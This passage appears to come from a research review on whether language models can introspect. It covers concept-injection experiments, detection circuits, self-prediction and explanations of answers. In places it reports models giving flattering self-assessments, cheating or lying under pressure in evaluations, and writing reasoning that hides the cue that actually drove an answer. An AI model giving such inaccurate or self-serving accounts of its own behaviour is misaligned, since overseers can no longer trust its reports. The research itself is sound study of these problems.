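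"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept. It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, and both models favoured concrete, common and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should instead tend to be close to it, such as "honey" for "sugar".

Injecting a concept makes a model more likely to talk about it, and Lederman and Mahowald use this effect to explain the correct guesses. They propose that the model detects a disturbance and starts to name something, and the injection then makes the right word more likely. They tested this by stopping the injection before the model began its answer. Qwen still detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection had been in later layers. Wrong guesses also appeared earlier, about 12 words into an answer, compared with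 about 15 to 43 words for correct ones, depending on the layer, as would be expected if the injection took time to override the model's default guess.

A further test replaced the model's "Ok." reply to the instructions with the concept word. This hint raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. When given the hint without an injection, the model still reported no injection.

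*Latent Introspection* gives some evidence on the other side. It tested a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by injecting a concept, removing the injection, and then asking the model to choose the concept from a numbered list of nine. In the best condition, the model's predictions at a late layer carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible log₂ 9 = 3.17. The model identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Information about the concept had clearly survived in the stored activations.

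Lederman and Mahowald reply that this information could affect the answer without any process recognising an injection. The stored activations for "death" could make the number beside "death" more likely in the same way that they would make the word itself more likely. In the 32-billion-weight model, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification, which suggests a shared process, but two larger models showed no significant relationship.

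A detector that responds to any disturbance would resemble the comparator that Pereira and colleagues suggested for movement, which reveals the size of an error but not which way the hand went.

### An injection or a strange prompt

Singh and colleagues ask what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's design, only the trials with altered activations contain anything unusual, so a model could succeed by responding to any irregularity rather than to the change in its internal state. To separate these possibilities, they added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to the concept.

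| Trial | Is anything unusual? | Did the experimenters alter the activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No |
| Injection | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt about an obsession | Yes | No |

When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they detected some injections and rarely gave false positives on ordinary control trials, as Claude had. But they also classified many of the obsession prompts as injections. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. With three options, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two answers but failed with three.

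*Latent Introspection* similarly found that the model detected changes about equally well whether it was told, correctly, that the experimenters had changed its activations or, incorrectly, that they had changed its weights. Accuracy was highest, at 84%, with a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient, placed after a passage of meaningless filler text.

These results count against the claim that models recognise injections as injections, but they are weaker evidence against self-monitoring. A prompt about an obsession also changes the activations, through normal input processing, and a model that reports this as an injection may be right that its state is unusual but wrong about the cause. People make comparable errors when they wrongly feel that they caused a light to come on. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might not identify where a state came from. They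 add that distinguishing injections from prompts wouldn't prove second-order representation either, since a simple detector could learn the signature of each.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) deny that anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection. They argue that a model that detects an internal change has introspective access if its report meets Lindsey's criteria. Much of this disagreement is about how strictly to define "introspection". Both sides can accept that some models respond to an unusual internal state when nothing in the text is unusual.

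### Labels made from a model's own activations

Other researchers have tested models without disturbing them. According to Singh and colleagues, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and recorded its activations. They chose a direction in activation space, measured how far each sentence's activations lay along it, and labelled sentences at one end 0 and those at the other end 1. Then they showed the model a series of labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. The model did well above chance, and Ji-An and colleagues concluded that it could monitor its own activations.

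The labels come from the activations, which in turn come from the text. If the chosen direction separates kind actions from cruel ones, the model can work out from the examples that cruel actions get a 1 and label the next sentence by reading it, as could a person with no access to the activations.

Singh and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on the model's initial representations of the words, before any layer has processed them in context. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. For labels based on a trained classifier, they also made a version in which the direction was unrelated to the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. That drop is weaker evidence, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from examples even for a system that can read its activations.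 But the success of the input-only classifiers shows that the original task doesn't require privileged access.

The same objection applies to a task by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). They gave models prompts that contradicted known facts, for example by naming a different capital for the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. They sorted the cases into three groups by how strongly the activations favoured the known answer, then asked the models to predict the group. For one set of labels, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. A classifier given only the names of two of the places involved, with no sign of the contradiction, was right 57% of the time.

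### The circuits behind a "yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the process behind these reports in Gemma 3 27B. It uses transcoders, separately trained networks that approximate part of a layer as a combination of simpler features.

Macar and colleagues found features that promote the answer "no" and called them gates. The gates are most active when there is no injection. Earlier layers contain a very large number of features called evidence carriers. Each responds to changes in its own direction, and together they reduce the gates' activity. When that activity is low enough, the model can answer "yes".

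A toy version shows how this would work. Suppose a gate's activity is

gate = 10 − total evidence,

and the model answers "no" whenever the gate is above 4. Injecting "bread" activates one group of carriers and produces 7 units of evidence, while injecting "justice" activates another group and produces 8. The gate falls to 3 or 2, and the model answers "yes" both times. A process that received only the gate's activity could not reliably tell which concept was present.

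Macar and colleagues tested the gates by resetting them during injection trials to the activity they had without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. To measure naming separately, they began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought. Resetting the gates then reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection and naming therefore depend on largely separate mechanisms, as Lederman and Mahowald had argued from behavioural evidence.

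Zou and colleagues studied three smaller models with a stricter task. They injected a concept into one of ten marked words, or into none, and the model had to answer with that word's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own output as a clue. Averaged over different kinds of label, the models located between 44% and 66% of the injections, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. These rates are for concepts that had already worked well in earlier trials. When there was no injection and the labels were digits in shuffled order, one model correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials.

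In each model, Zou and colleagues found 32 attention heads (the units that carry information between positions) that influenced whether the model reported a location at all, and one or two heads in a later layer that influenced which location it reported. They then combined the 32 heads' outputs from a trial with an injection at one word with the later heads' outputs from a trial with an injection at another. The model usually reported the word from the later heads' trial. When they reset the 32 heads to their activity without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", although the later heads still carried a location.

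Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing the attention part of any one layer hardly affected detection in Gemma 3 27B. The studies used different models and tasks, and reporting a location requires information about position. Zou and colleagues also searched for heads that work together, which tests of single heads or layers can miss. They criticise transcoders because they may find features that the model doesn't use.

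In both studies, deciding whether to report a change is partly separate from identifying what or where it was. This partly meets Singh and colleagues' requirement for a dissociable process, but it does not show that anything in the circuit represents the model's other representations. Many of the gate features are active around ordinary negative answers, which suggests a general tendency to answer "no" that unusual activity can interrupt. The circuit could be an elaborate version of Singh and colleagues' threshold rule, with thousands of weak detectors in place of one measurement. As far as anyone has traced it, the circuit also contains no forward model, since the carriers respond to the activity itself and don't need to compare it with a prediction.

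### Where the ability comes from

Gemma's ability to detect injected thoughts depends on its post-training. Before post-training, it reported a thought on 42% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one. Macar and colleagues then tested OLMo 3.1 32B at each stage of its training. Its reports were still inaccurate after training on example answers but became accurate after direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The subject of these pairs made little difference to the result.

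Post-training also seems to suppress models' reports of their internal states. Many chat models learn to deny that they have thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, the 32-billion-weight model almost always answered "no", but its middle layers favoured "yes" after an injection, and the last few layers reversed this. A document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.3% to 39.9% after an injection, and from 0.2% to 0.8% without an injection. The same document made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate, so the effect isn't general.

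### Training models to report injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect injected concepts and name them. They used 500 concepts in training and tested the models on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 7.9% of injections before training and 95.5% afterwards. Once trained, it named 71.2% of the concepts correctly and had no false positives. Two of the smaller models detected only 43% and 50% of injections after training.

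The trained models had learned to recognise patterns similar to those used in training. Rivera and Africa made concept patterns by several other methods and compared them with the training patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Gemma 2 9B detected about 90% or more of the injections when the similarity was about 0.8 or higher, 64% when it was 0.7, and fewer than 10% when it was below 0.3. It also ignored 94% of random patterns of the same size, although its training had included random patterns too. The untrained models, by contrast, seem to respond to many kinds of disturbance.

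Training reduced Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%, though slightly weakening the change to the model recovered part of the loss without reducing detection. Detecting an injection did not help the models resist it. When Rivera and Africa injected patterns that favoured wrong answers to factual questions, the trained models gave those answers more often than the untrained ones did. These models could report an injection without correcting for its effects, whereas people in the drawing experiment corrected their movements without being able to report how.

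Hahami and colleagues trained small models to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection. The accuracy of the Llama model with 1 billion weights rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, averaged over layers and strengths. They also report that the training transferred to a new task, choosing which of two sentences contained the stronger injection. Average accuracy on this task rose from 30.2% to as much as 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, though it reached 100% in the best settings.

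### Accurate reports of the wrong thing

A model can learn to report an internal state accurately without using that state. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report simple internal values, such as the activity of one neuron (a unit in the network) at a given word. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched the true values on new text.

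They then replaced the neuron's value while the model was running. If the report depended on the neuron, it should have followed the new value, but for most neurons in later layers it did not. Suppose a neuron is usually active when the text is in French. A model could learn to report a high value whenever it reads French, and it would keep doing so after an experimenter set the neuron to zero. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. In Lindsey's terms, such a report is accurate but not grounded.

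Reports about neurons in early layers followed the replacement values more closely, with correlations of up to 0.86. A change in an early layer can affect more of the later processing than one in a late layer. To improve the other reports, Tang and colleagues replaced the neuron's value on some training trials and rewarded the model for reporting the replacement value. Its reports then followed the replacement values much better and remained accurate for natural values. They also stayed more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, where a shortcut such as reporting a high value whenever the text is French is more likely to fail.

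### Revealing an ability or installing one

If a model reports its internal states only after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have revealed an existing ability or created a new mechanism for the task. Singh and colleagues therefore exclude fine-tuned models from their experiments.

The best evidence that the ability already exists comes from Macar and colleagues, who trained a single pattern and added it to Gemma's activations on every trial. This raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points and produced no false positives. The pattern is the same whether or not a concept has been injected, so it can't by itself distinguish the two cases. The rest of the network must already have contained the information and much of the processing needed to use it. Macar and colleagues think the pattern mainly makes the model more likely to report what it has detected.

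Rivera and Africa changed far more of the network but reached a partly similar conclusion. In the trained model, different injected patterns turn towards a common direction as they pass through the layers, and the report depends on that direction. The untrained model transforms the patterns in a similarly regular way, but into directions that do not trigger a report, so Rivera and Africa infer that training redirected an existing computation.

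Tang and colleagues' training seems to have given their models a separate connection for each value they learned to report, rather than a general ability to inspect activations. The training carried over to other positions in the text but not to neurons or layers that it had left out, and models needed more training data to report more neurons. A general ability should have transferred more widely.

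Whether training reveals an existing ability to report internal states or creates a new one depends on the task. Some chat models already have a general response to disturbance, built partly by ordinary post-training, which a prompt or a small adjustment can turn into a report. For reporting the values of particular neurons, the evidence suggests that training has to build new connections.

### Information in the activations and information in the report

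*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight models with between 0.5 and 15 billion weights could tell if something had altered their processing. In more than 78,000 measurements, none did better than chance. Their combined score was 0.5007, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. The test could detect success, because a model trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials.

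The activations nevertheless contained information about the changes. Ferrara trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations from outside, and it detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. One Qwen model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but with less confidence when its activations had changed. Using this confidence alone to detect the changes gave a score of 0.647. Similarly, people who denied that a cursor had deviated were less confident when they were wrong.

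In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tracked the two kinds of information through a model's training. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations at one of them, and asked the model which one. On the same trials, they tested whether a linear probe could identify the sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

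| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Guessing | 11.1% | 11.1% |

Early in training, the location could be read almost perfectly from outside the model, but the model's own answers were at chance. It later learned to report the location without any post-training. This is compatible with Macar and colleagues' results, because their models had to say whether anything had happened, rather than where.

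The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model had no examples. The figures in the table come from a very strong disturbance at the first layer, four times the size of typical activations. When Rubin and colleagues applied it at layer 6 instead, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. They chose the main setting after looking at the results for many others.

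Even an untrained network with random weights carries some of this information. In the same set-up, the probe identified the sentence 37% of the time. In a separate test without a question, Rubin and colleagues disturbed three random networks more strongly and read the activations 256 tokens after the end of the list. The probe was still right 21.5% of the time, compared with about 11% without a disturbance. A disturbance spreads because attention copies information forward, whether or not the network uses it.

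The random network is like the car with no temperature sensor, because its activations carry information that someone outside can read with a probe. The partly trained model's wrong answers show only that the information does not reach its report, since some other process might use it. In the released model the information does reach the report, but Rubin and colleagues have not shown that the model uses the same features as the probe. They also point out that a strong disturbance leaves an easily read trace, so a model that can locate such a disturbance may still be unable to report the steps it took to reach an ordinary answer.

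## Whether language models can predict and explain their own behaviour

An injected concept is a state that experimenters put into a model, but users more often want to know what a model would do in some situation or why it gave a particular answer. To predict its own behaviour, a model needs something like a forward model of itself that predicts the controller's next choice rather than the plant's response to that choice.

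Suppose a user asks a language model, "If I told you to name an animal, would the second letter of your answer be a vowel?" The model could work out that it would answer "tiger", without writing the word, and check the second letter. It could also rely on knowledge from its training, such as that it usually answers "tiger". If it is already naming an animal, it could read the choice from its current activations.

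Of these ways a language model could predict its own behaviour, using stored knowledge is the closest to using the forward model in an arm controller, which is separate from the arm and learned from the arm's past movements. Rerunning the computation uses the controller itself and holds back the output.

| Way of predicting | If further training changes the model's behaviour | If the answer would be long |
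|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the computation | The prediction changes too | Fails, because the model cannot run all the steps silently |
| Stored knowledge | The prediction may be out of date | Can succeed |
| Reading a current state | The prediction changes too | Covers only what the model has already worked out |

A model can also predict itself correctly by knowing what most models do. Researchers therefore compare its predictions with those of an outside predictor.

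### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the answer would be an even number, what its second character would be, or whether it would favour wealth. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The experimenters then gave each model the actual prompt in a separate conversation, so the prediction could not influence the answer.

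Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. It beat the guessing strategy for some properties but not for others, such as the third word of its answer.

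In the main test, Llama learned to predict its own behaviour, and GPT-4o learned to predict Llama's behaviour from the same number and mix of examples. Llama's predictions were more accurate by 17 percentage points, even though GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. Binder and colleagues concluded that Llama had privileged access to facts about its own behaviour.

They suggest self-simulation as a natural explanation, in which the model computes its answer internally and then extracts the requested property. Llama's advantage would then come only from having Llama's weights, and an outsider with a copy of Llama would have it too. If Llama would say "tiger" and GPT-4o would say "lion", GPT-4o has to learn from examples how Llama differs from it, while Llama only has to work out its own answer.

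Two further results fit this explanation. When the team gave a trained model more training that changed its behaviour, its predictions of that behaviour changed to match, although the new training included no descriptions of it. The models also failed to predict their behaviour when the answer would be long, such as a story, which would be hard to simulate without writing it. The published version of *Looking Inward* therefore claims success only for simple tasks.

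### Is the advantage just similarity?

Llama may predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does simply because GPT-4o differs from it in many ways. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by including pairs of almost identical models. They used 21 models with between 1.5 and 405 billion publicly available weights, and gave them no extra training.

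Their first experiment concerned grammar. For two sentences that differ slightly, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", they measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it gives them:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

They also asked the model which sentence was better English and calculated a second, stated preference from the probabilities of its possible replies. If a model draws on its own probabilities when it replies, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a very similar model.

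Suppose model A's stated preferences correlate at 0.20 with its own direct preferences, at 0.15 with those of an unrelated model B, and at 0.20 with those of model C, which differs from A only in the random numbers that started its training. The higher correlation with A's preferences than with B's then comes from the similarity between A and C rather than from self-knowledge.

Song and colleagues found that a model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences no better than the similarity between models would predict. Correlations between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, although most models judged the sentences accurately by either method. The researchers got the same result in a second experiment, where they asked models which of two words better continued a text, using news, encyclopedia articles, nonsense and random strings of words.

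Nearly identical models had such similar direct preferences that a model using its own probabilities could have shown little advantage. Less similar pairs left more room for an advantage, but none appeared. This is good evidence that models not trained to predict their own behaviour don't use their own sentence probabilities when asked about grammar. It is weaker evidence about Binder and colleagues' trained models, which may have learned to simulate short answers.

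Sampling temperature is a simpler example of why an accurate report needs an outside comparison. Temperature controls how random the sampler's choices are. If the network gives token i a score sᵢ, the sampler picks it with probability proportional to exp(sᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. A lead of 2 points makes one token 7.4 times as likely as another at T = 1, but only 2.7 times as likely at T = 2. Temperature is set in the sampler, so the network can detect it only through the tokens the sampler picks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that correctly identified its temperature after writing a sentence, but a different model that read the same prompt and sentence could identify it equally well.

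### A claim of privileged access in 2026

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) claims that large models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning the rules that determine what they write. It compares short-range self-prediction to the forward models of motor control. In three tests, a model has to predict one of the first ten words of its answer, predict its choice in an ethical dilemma, or work out which of five similar questions led to one of its answers. In a fourth test, the model gives clues to a secret word and a fresh copy of the model has to guess it.

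They chose tasks on which models tend to give different answers, and did no training. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the other models had not been shown the target's behaviour, so they had less information about it than GPT-4o had in Binder and colleagues' test. The comparison also did not control for similarity between the models. The result is compatible with privileged access, but it would be the same if each model predicted that every target would answer as it would itself.

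The ethical dilemmas provide a more interesting result. Naphade and colleagues let GPT-5.2 reason in writing before choosing, and recorded how often it chose each option. They compared these choices with its immediate answers and with its predictions, made without written reasoning, of what it would eventually choose. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree:

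KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

GPT-5.2's predictions of its choices after reasoning were closer to those choices than its immediate answers were. To see how this is measured, suppose a model chooses option A 80% of the time after reasoning. If it predicts 70%, the divergence is about 0.03, and if its immediate answers favour A 40% of the time, their divergence is about 0.33.

To find a mechanism, the researchers looked inside Qwen3-32B. When they asked for a prediction instead of an immediate answer, attention at a late layer spread over more of the text, which they call attention diffusion. Copying the attention pattern from a prediction run into an immediate-answer run reproduced 23.9% of the shift between the two answers. They conjecture that the wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

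If so, the model predicts its considered choice by running a quick version of the computation that would produce it, attending a little more carefully to the dilemma. A model asked what a thoughtful person would choose might spread its attention in the same way. This mechanism does not require the model to represent its own policy.

They also trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to certain prompts with arbitrary words. Afterwards it was better at answering questions it had never seen in training, such as "What will my first word likely be?" This looks more like stored knowledge, because the training linked each prompt to a word and the new question drew on the same link.

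### Reporting learned preferences

A model might also know the general rule behind its choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models rules that they could not have guessed. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between apartments. Each character gave a random weight between −100 and 100 to each of five features and chose the option with the higher total:

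total = Σ wᵢ xᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i and xᵢ is how much of that feature the option has, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The following example uses three features.

| Feature | Weight | Apartment A | Apartment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | +60 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ceiling height | −80 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Quiet | +20 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | −14 | +26 |

This character chooses apartment B, mainly because of its low ceilings. The training examples showed only the options and the choice, never the weights.

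GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini each learned from 5,000 such choices. Plunkett and colleagues then used new choices to estimate the weights the models were actually using, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each feature. The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Before this training, the same models gave reports almost unrelated to these weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense cannot explain the result.

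The experimenters next trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to about 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the experimenters had not instilled. This second improvement is harder to interpret, because a model may use common sense both to choose a holiday and to describe what matters in a holiday.

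The models could have inferred the weights from their training data, though no description stated them and they could not be inferred from choices in the same conversation. Each character made 50 choices in the training data, which is enough for an outsider to estimate five weights by standard statistics. The model may have formed a similar summary during training, roughly "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", and used it to answer the question. It would then be using a stored fact about Macbeth, which someone who had helped him find an apartment might also know.

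Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. Instead of introspecting, the models could have simulated a few choices and inferred the weights from them, or the training could have taught choices and descriptions as two separate habits. Only an experiment on the mechanism could distinguish these explanations.

### Where the choices and the reports come from

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the task on Qwen3 models and followed them through training. They trained only on choices, using an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model. In the largest model, which has 32 billion weights, choices became accurate long before reports did.

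| Stage of training | Correlation of choices with the intended weights | Correlation of reports with the model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Late | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The early model followed its preferences fairly well but could not describe them. The smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights tended to report the opposite of their real preferences, and nobody has explained why.

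Atkinson and colleagues located the preferences by switching off the adapter layer by layer. The preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier in the late model than in the early model. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so information that appears too late in the stack may guide a choice without reaching the layers that would put it into words. Results from a model with 14 billion weights and 40 layers supported this idea. The model could not report its preferences accurately when the team trained all its layers, but its reports were much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

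They then trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on a new character. In each pair, the adapter built on the early model gave inaccurate reports and the one built on the late model gave accurate reports. For every adapter, they estimated how much each part contributed to choices and to reports. The average cosine similarity between these two sets of contributions was 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, the parts that mattered most for one task also reproduced much of the behaviour in the other. This took 8 to 12 times fewer parts than in the inaccurate reporters.

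These results make it unlikely that the accurate models learned to choose and to describe their choices as unrelated skills. Their reports appear to be grounded, meaning they come from some of the same learned weights as the choices. However, a model could use the same stored information about Macbeth for both tasks without observing itself choose. The evidence therefore favours self-reports based on stored knowledge that also drives the behaviour they describe.

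The method separates groups of models better than individual ones, because the similarity scores overlap. A model with a low score might still report accurately, perhaps through a separate mechanism that happens to be right. The preferences also followed a very simple rule, a sum with five weights, and most of a model's behaviour has no rule that compact.

### Predicting ordinary behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested what models know about their existing behaviour. Their nine evaluations included tests of bias, lying under pressure, misuse of tools and cheating on tasks. In one, a user objected after a model answered an exam question correctly. They measured how often the model abandoned its correct answer in each exam subject and asked it to predict those rates. The study included three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and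 six smaller ones.

The table shows how well different answers predicted a model's behaviour, as average correlations.

| Information given | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the questions improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The average behaviour of the other models predicted the target model's behaviour better than any of these answers did, with a correlation of 0.53. Blandfort and Pawar also found that each model's answers correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27).

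A model cannot show self-knowledge where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the behaviour was specific to each model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.75, the share is 0.36. For academic ability the share was only about 0.04, because models find the same subjects hard. For some tasks in which the model acted as an agent it was as high as 0.97, so there was plenty to know, but the models still predicted themselves poorly. These tasks are also hard to predict for another reason, since the model saw only the opening of a long interaction.

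The frontier models were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, although the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a small improvement. Some of their predictions were better overall, but those predictions fitted other models' behaviour about equally well.

Models consistently rated themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. The rates of harmful behaviour they estimated for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower, and the rates they estimated on the test of ability were higher. Blandfort and Pawar therefore advise developers who cannot measure a model's behaviour directly to ask about AI agents in general, or to measure a similar model.

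When models saw the exact questions, their answers about themselves helped slightly to predict their behaviour, beyond what the other models' average behaviour could predict (a partial correlation of 0.12). This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, but the answers could also reflect details of the questions that the other models' average did not capture.

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to report it, but the training did not solve the problem because it also changed the behaviour. If a model that gives in to 30% of objections learns to report "30%", but the training lowers the rate to 20%, its report is out of date. A second round of training might change the rate again. The same difficulty arises in MacKay's example of a deterministic brain, where a true description of the brain stops being true once its owner believes it.

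Blandfort and Pawar suggest why their results differ from those of Binder and colleagues. When a model answers one prompt, its activations contain the information that determines the answer, so training can teach the model to use that information in a report. No single computation contains a rate over hundreds of situations, so to report one, the model would have to simulate many cases or store a summary. Ordinary training does little to encourage either. The characters' weights are an exception because the training examples repeated one simple rule until the model could represent it compactly.

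### Explaining an answer

A model that predicts its own answer perfectly can still explain wrongly how it reached it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. If the rough estimate is between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

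That method gives the right answer and is how most texts explain addition, so the model's account probably describes how people add. The result does not show which method the model used, just as the identical commands did not show how each of the two controllers had computed them. Nothing in the account suggests that it drew on the model's own intermediate steps. People make a similar mistake when they give plausible reasons for choosing a pair of stockings.

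Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" and later steps use the carried 1, the text is part of the calculation as well as a description of it. But the text can leave out things that affect the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, for instance by arranging the example questions so that the correct option was always (A). Models often followed the cue but justified the answer with reasoning that did not mention it.

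Experimenters can easily test the effect of a planted cue by removing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied the same idea to odd behaviour in realistic conversations. For example, when Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min", it said that randomNum(10, 2) gives values from 2 to 9, although it gives values from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

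The same method found cases in reasoning models where the written reasoning did not reveal the cause. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a warning by Hase and Potts (2026) about tests that use only planted cues. A training method that raised performance by 35 percentage points on such a test raised it by only 2 points on more general questions.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to a prompt would change their behaviour. The training worked and carried over to new kinds of conversation. The trained models predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had received no such training and could read only the conversation. To test for privileged access, the team then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Both models are small, however,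 and Li and colleagues did find that models trained on data about themselves had an advantage in tests with planted cues.

Training models to write free-form explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict what the trained model would do, but their confident, specific claims were often wrong and misled stronger models.

Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three tools that describe another model's activations, but none improved its predictions either. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's descriptions stated the connection explicitly for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. The tools may have missed the connection, or it may be in the network's weights and not in its activations. In that case, a model that could read all its current activations might still be unable to explain why it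 gave an answer.

### How far to trust each kind of report

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models can estimate fairly well whether their own answers are correct. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models that saw the exact questions predicted their results in different subjects with a correlation of 0.43. A model's results correlated more strongly, at 0.62, with other models' predictions about themselves, because a hard question is usually hard for every model. A model can therefore be right about what it knows without privileged access to its internal states.

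| Kind of report | Example | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | "I would probably get this right" | Moderately accurate, but mostly from the difficulty of the question |
| A single short answer | "My answer would be an even number" | Moderately accurate after training, probably by rerunning the computation |
| Instilled preferences | "I give ceiling height a weight of −80" | Fairly accurate in some large models, probably from stored knowledge |
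| Ordinary dispositions | "I would not give in to pressure" | Weak, generic and flattering |
| Current states | "I notice a thought about bread" | Some models detect artificial changes, unreliably and often without identifying them |
| Procedures | "I carried the 1" | Weakest, unless the written steps are the ones the model used |

Of these, a model most plausibly has an advantage over an outsider in knowing its current states, since the text of the conversation contains no trace of an injected concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, mentions another result in favour of privileged access. Researchers sometimes train one language model to interpret the activations of another, and this usually works better when the interpreter starts as a copy of the model it interprets. The original model must therefore already contain much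 of what is needed to decode its own activations. However, the advantage could come from a shared internal code, and it appears only after researchers have fed the activations to the copy and trained it to describe them.
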